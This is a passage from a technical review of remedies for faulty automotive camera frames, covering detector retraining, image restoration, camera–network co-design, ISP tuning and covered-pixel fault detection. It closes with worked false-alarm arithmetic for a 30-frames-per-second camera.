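Training on strips raised Faster R-CNN's score by 0.04, but extra clean training alone raised it by 0.02, so the strips account for only half of the gain. DETR and YOLOX got worse with extra clean training, perhaps because 150 passes through 700 images made them overfit. Training DETR and YOLOX on strips therefore gave scores 0.09 and 0.07 higher than extra clean training did, but only 0.06 and 0.03 higher than those of the original detectors, which a vehicle would otherwise use.

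Zhang and colleagues don't report scores on clean images after training on strips, so we don't know whether the remedy lowers those scores. They also acknowledge that their simulation produced both the training and the test strips. Their 300 photographs with real strips would make a good final test.

### Restoring the frame first

Restoration cleans the detector's input and leaves the detector unchanged. Whether this helps depends partly on the object's size. Suppose an object is 30 grey levels brighter than its background, the noise is 10 levels, and a simple filter averages each 3×3 block.

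| Object | Contrast after filtering | Noise after filtering | Contrast-to-noise ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car, many pixels wide | 30 | 3.3 | 3 → 9 |
| Distant pole, 1 pixel wide | 10 | 3.3 | 3 → 3 |
| Distant lamp, 1 pixel in all | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3 → 1 |

The filter makes the car easier to detect, but it doesn't help with the pole and nearly erases the lamp. Better filters adapt to edges, but they can still confuse a faint lamp with noise. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trade-off in vehicle cameras, where heavy noise reduction can remove the brightness gradients that many vision algorithms need.

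Denoising doesn't always reduce accuracy on small objects, however. *Can Optical Denoising Clean Sonar Images?* (2025) applied nine noise-reduction models to images before passing them to four detectors, and on one dataset the AP for small objects generally rose. Results by object size also need checking. *Degradation-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration via Latent Prior Encoding* (2025) reports an AP after restoration of 44.9% for small objects and 35.1% for large ones. Detectors usually do better on large objects, so the size labels may be in the wrong order.

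In *DriveGuard*, Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides placed an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and rebuilds it, ahead of the segmentation model DeepLabv3. They trained it to turn distorted frames back into clean ones. On simulated streets with various kinds of noise, blank patches and lines, a plain autoencoder gave an average IoU of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 from a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The best autoencoder, which also used the previous frame, reached 0.30.

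The plain autoencoder also damaged clean frames, reducing the share of pixels that segmentation labelled correctly from 74.9% to about 60%. The version that also used the previous frame avoided this loss and was the only one that could fill in blank patches. In one example, it restored a missing arrow on the road. But a dead column is in the same place in both frames, so the previous frame can't supply the missing pixels unless the scene has moved. Papachristodoulou and colleagues trained and tested the autoencoder on the same kinds of distortion, so their results don't show how it handles an unfamiliar fault.

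Making an image look better doesn't guarantee better detection. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which restoring bad-weather images did not necessarily give the best detection results. One response is to train the restorer and the detector together, as *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) did for haze and darkness. It beat the other methods it tested by 2.0 to 2.9 points of mean average precision on two sets of real images.

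*CoRE-UIR* (2026), a study of aerial images, offers a good template for testing restoration alone. It trained a detector only on clean images, froze it, and scored it on clean, degraded and restored versions. The useful figure is the recovered share of the loss:

recovered share = (restored score − degraded score) / (clean score − degraded score)

The method recovered 75.7% of the lost mAP50. A test for vehicle use should also include a detector retrained on degraded images, which might perform as well without adding delay.

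Repairing frames before detection can add considerable delay. *REVIVE* (2026), which repairs frames from vandalised vehicle cameras, adds 22.7 milliseconds per frame. If repair and detection run in turn on the same processor, that leaves only about 10 of the 33 milliseconds between frames for detection. The detector in that study took 145 milliseconds on a non-automotive computer. Running the two steps in parallel on separate chips would maintain the frame rate, but each result would still arrive 22.7 milliseconds later, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 0.45 metres. *REVIVE* uses a quality check to decide when to apply a repair, so clean frames do not have to be repaired.

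A simpler remedy for colour strips may be for the receiver to replace each damaged row with a copy of the row two places above, which has the same colour filters, instead of dropping it. The rows below would then keep their correct colours and positions. The receiver already detects damaged rows with a checksum, a short code that reveals errors in transmitted data, as Zhang and colleagues explain. This proposal needs testing on a real receiver, and it would not remove rainbow bands. *Anti-ESIA* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a different remedy, which deliberately discards part of the image. According to the simulation study by Zhang and colleagues, this preserves at least about 80% of a model's original performance.

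### Designing the camera and the model together

Co-design adjusts the camera and the network together, whereas engineers usually choose a camera first and then train a network to process its images. Khan and Gauch (2025), in *Learning to Sense for Driving*, simulated a camera with lens blur, exposure, colour filters, noise and rounding, and connected it to a small segmentation network. Every step is differentiable or has a workable approximation, so the training software can calculate how a small change to a colour filter would affect the segmentation error and adjust the filter to reduce it. They first trained the network with the lens fixed, then trained the lens and network together.

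The model reached an mIoU of 67.2% on KITTI-360, a set of labelled street scenes, with 0.47 million parameters. The paper compares this with 68.1% for a DeepLabv3+ model of about 42 million parameters, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Khan and Gauch measured theirs on validation images, while the DeepLabv3+ score is a confidence-weighted score from the public leaderboard.

The more important comparison is with the same network given images from an ordinary camera. Khan and Gauch list that baseline and claim a gain of up to 6.8 points over fixed cameras, but they give no table of the scores. Their evidence for robustness to noise consists of example pictures. The speed is also unclear, because the paper reports both 6.5 milliseconds per frame at 192×640 pixels and about 28 frames per second at "automotive resolution". If processing time scaled with pixel count, a 1920×1080 frame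 would take about 110 milliseconds, or about 9 frames per second.

The paper lists noise strength and bit depth among the settings that training can adjust, although it also gives fixed starting values. If training did reduce the noise, the score would improve even if no one could build such a sensor. The stated noise values are also mild, equivalent to about 4,400 electrons in a white pixel. A fair test would fix the noise at levels measured on a real sensor, including at night, and train the same network with and without the adjustable camera.

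Tuning the ISP is a similar but cheaper remedy, because it needs no new lens or sensor. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) chooses processing steps for each image to help the detector, and did best with only two or three. Yahiaoui and colleagues tuned sharpening on finished images, as a stand-in for ISP tuning, and improved pedestrian detection accuracy by 14%. They also describe cameras with two processing chains, one for the driver's display and one for the vision system. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* reports Molloy and colleagues' finding that changes in ISP settings harm some detectors more than others, so a setting that helps one model needs retesting with another.

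### Recognising a faulty frame

A vehicle that detects an unreliable frame can give more weight to radar or slow down. But an unusual image may just show an unusual scene. In their 2026 detection study, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by monitoring optically black pixels, the covered pixels that also help cameras correct for dark current. These pixels never receive light, so their values shouldn't depend on the scene. They sit at the end of each row, so interference that disturbs the row also disturbs them.

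The basic rule compares a covered pixel's value K with a threshold θ and raises an alarm if K > θ. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and sets:

θ = N⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here N is the cumulative distribution of the pixel's normal noise, so an undisturbed reading stays at or below θ with probability 1 − ε. The paper gives the threshold as N⁻¹(ε), which is probably a mistake, because with a small ε it would flag nearly every undisturbed reading.

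One of the sensors has 31,104 covered pixels. Even at ε = 0.001, about 31 of them would give false high readings in every normal frame, so a single high reading is not a reliable way to flag a frame. Zhang and colleagues get more consistent results from the standard deviation of all the covered pixels, which averaged 1.5 in normal frames and 40.4 in disturbed ones.

They measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC) and the equal error rate. The AUC is the chance that a disturbed frame has a higher standard deviation than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed disturbances are equally common.

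| Image sensor | Threshold | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 3.03 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 4.60 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 5.83 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4.73 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The paper's headline figures, an AUC of up to 99.6% and an equal error rate as low as 0.027, are both for the OV5647 sensor, although two other sensors had lower error rates. Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to produce the equal error rate on the frames they collected, so the rates could be worse on new frames. The check takes 0.135 milliseconds on a small single-board computer.

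### What the laboratory left out

Most camera makers don't give users access to the covered pixels, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by covering ordinary ones. They tested sensors between 14 and 50 °C and found little change in normal frames. A camera in a car parked in the sun can get hotter than that. As a rule of thumb, dark current doubles every 7 °C, so it would be eight times as high at 71 °C as at 50 °C.

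They leave ageing to future work, but it matters because a single defective pixel could raise an alarm in every frame. By a rough calculation, if one of the 31,104 covered pixels became stuck 1,000 units above the rest, the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to about 5.9, above the threshold of 3.03. Software could ignore known defects, but it would need an up-to-date list of them.

The experiments didn't vary the camera's gain. A camera that raises its gain eightfold at night could turn noise of 1.5 units into as much as 12, so the threshold probably has to change with the gain. The experiments also took place indoors, without a moving vehicle's vibration, temperature changes or electrical noise from motors, so the false-alarm rate on the road could be quite different. Because the covered pixels receive no light, this method can't detect the sun glare, fog and dust in the Tesla investigation.

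### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 1,080 false alarms in that time. At the OV5647's rate of 2.7%, it would raise 2,916. Suppose real interference lasts one second in that hour and the check catches 97% of the 30 affected frames. At the 1% rate, there would be 29 correct alarms and about 1,080 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real, and a car that braked at each alarm would be undriveable.

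The usual solution is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. If errors in neighbouring frames are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about one false warning every nine hours. Waiting for three frames takes a tenth of a second, which is short enough for the dry main road in the earlier example, where the longest tolerable gap was 0.32 seconds.

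But the errors may not be independent, because a hot sensor or a noisy power supply affects many successive frames. If a false alarm in one frame raises the chance of another in the next from 1% to 50%, while the overall rate stays at 1%, the same rule gives about 135 false warnings an hour.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that interference would escape detection for 30 frames with a probability of 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, assuming that detection in each frame is independent. A steady, weak disturbance that stays below the threshold in one frame will probably stay below it in the next, so the true probability could be far higher. On that main road, a gap of 10 frames is already too long, so interference can matter even if it is detected within a second.

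Testers can estimate the rate of false warnings by counting them over whole drives. If the vehicle gives no false warnings in 300 hours of normal driving, the true rate is below about one per 100 hours with 95% confidence. Those hours should include hot days, cold nights and old cameras. To measure missed interference, testers can replay recorded disturbances of different strengths and lengths and count how many continue past the tolerable gap without a response from the vehicle.
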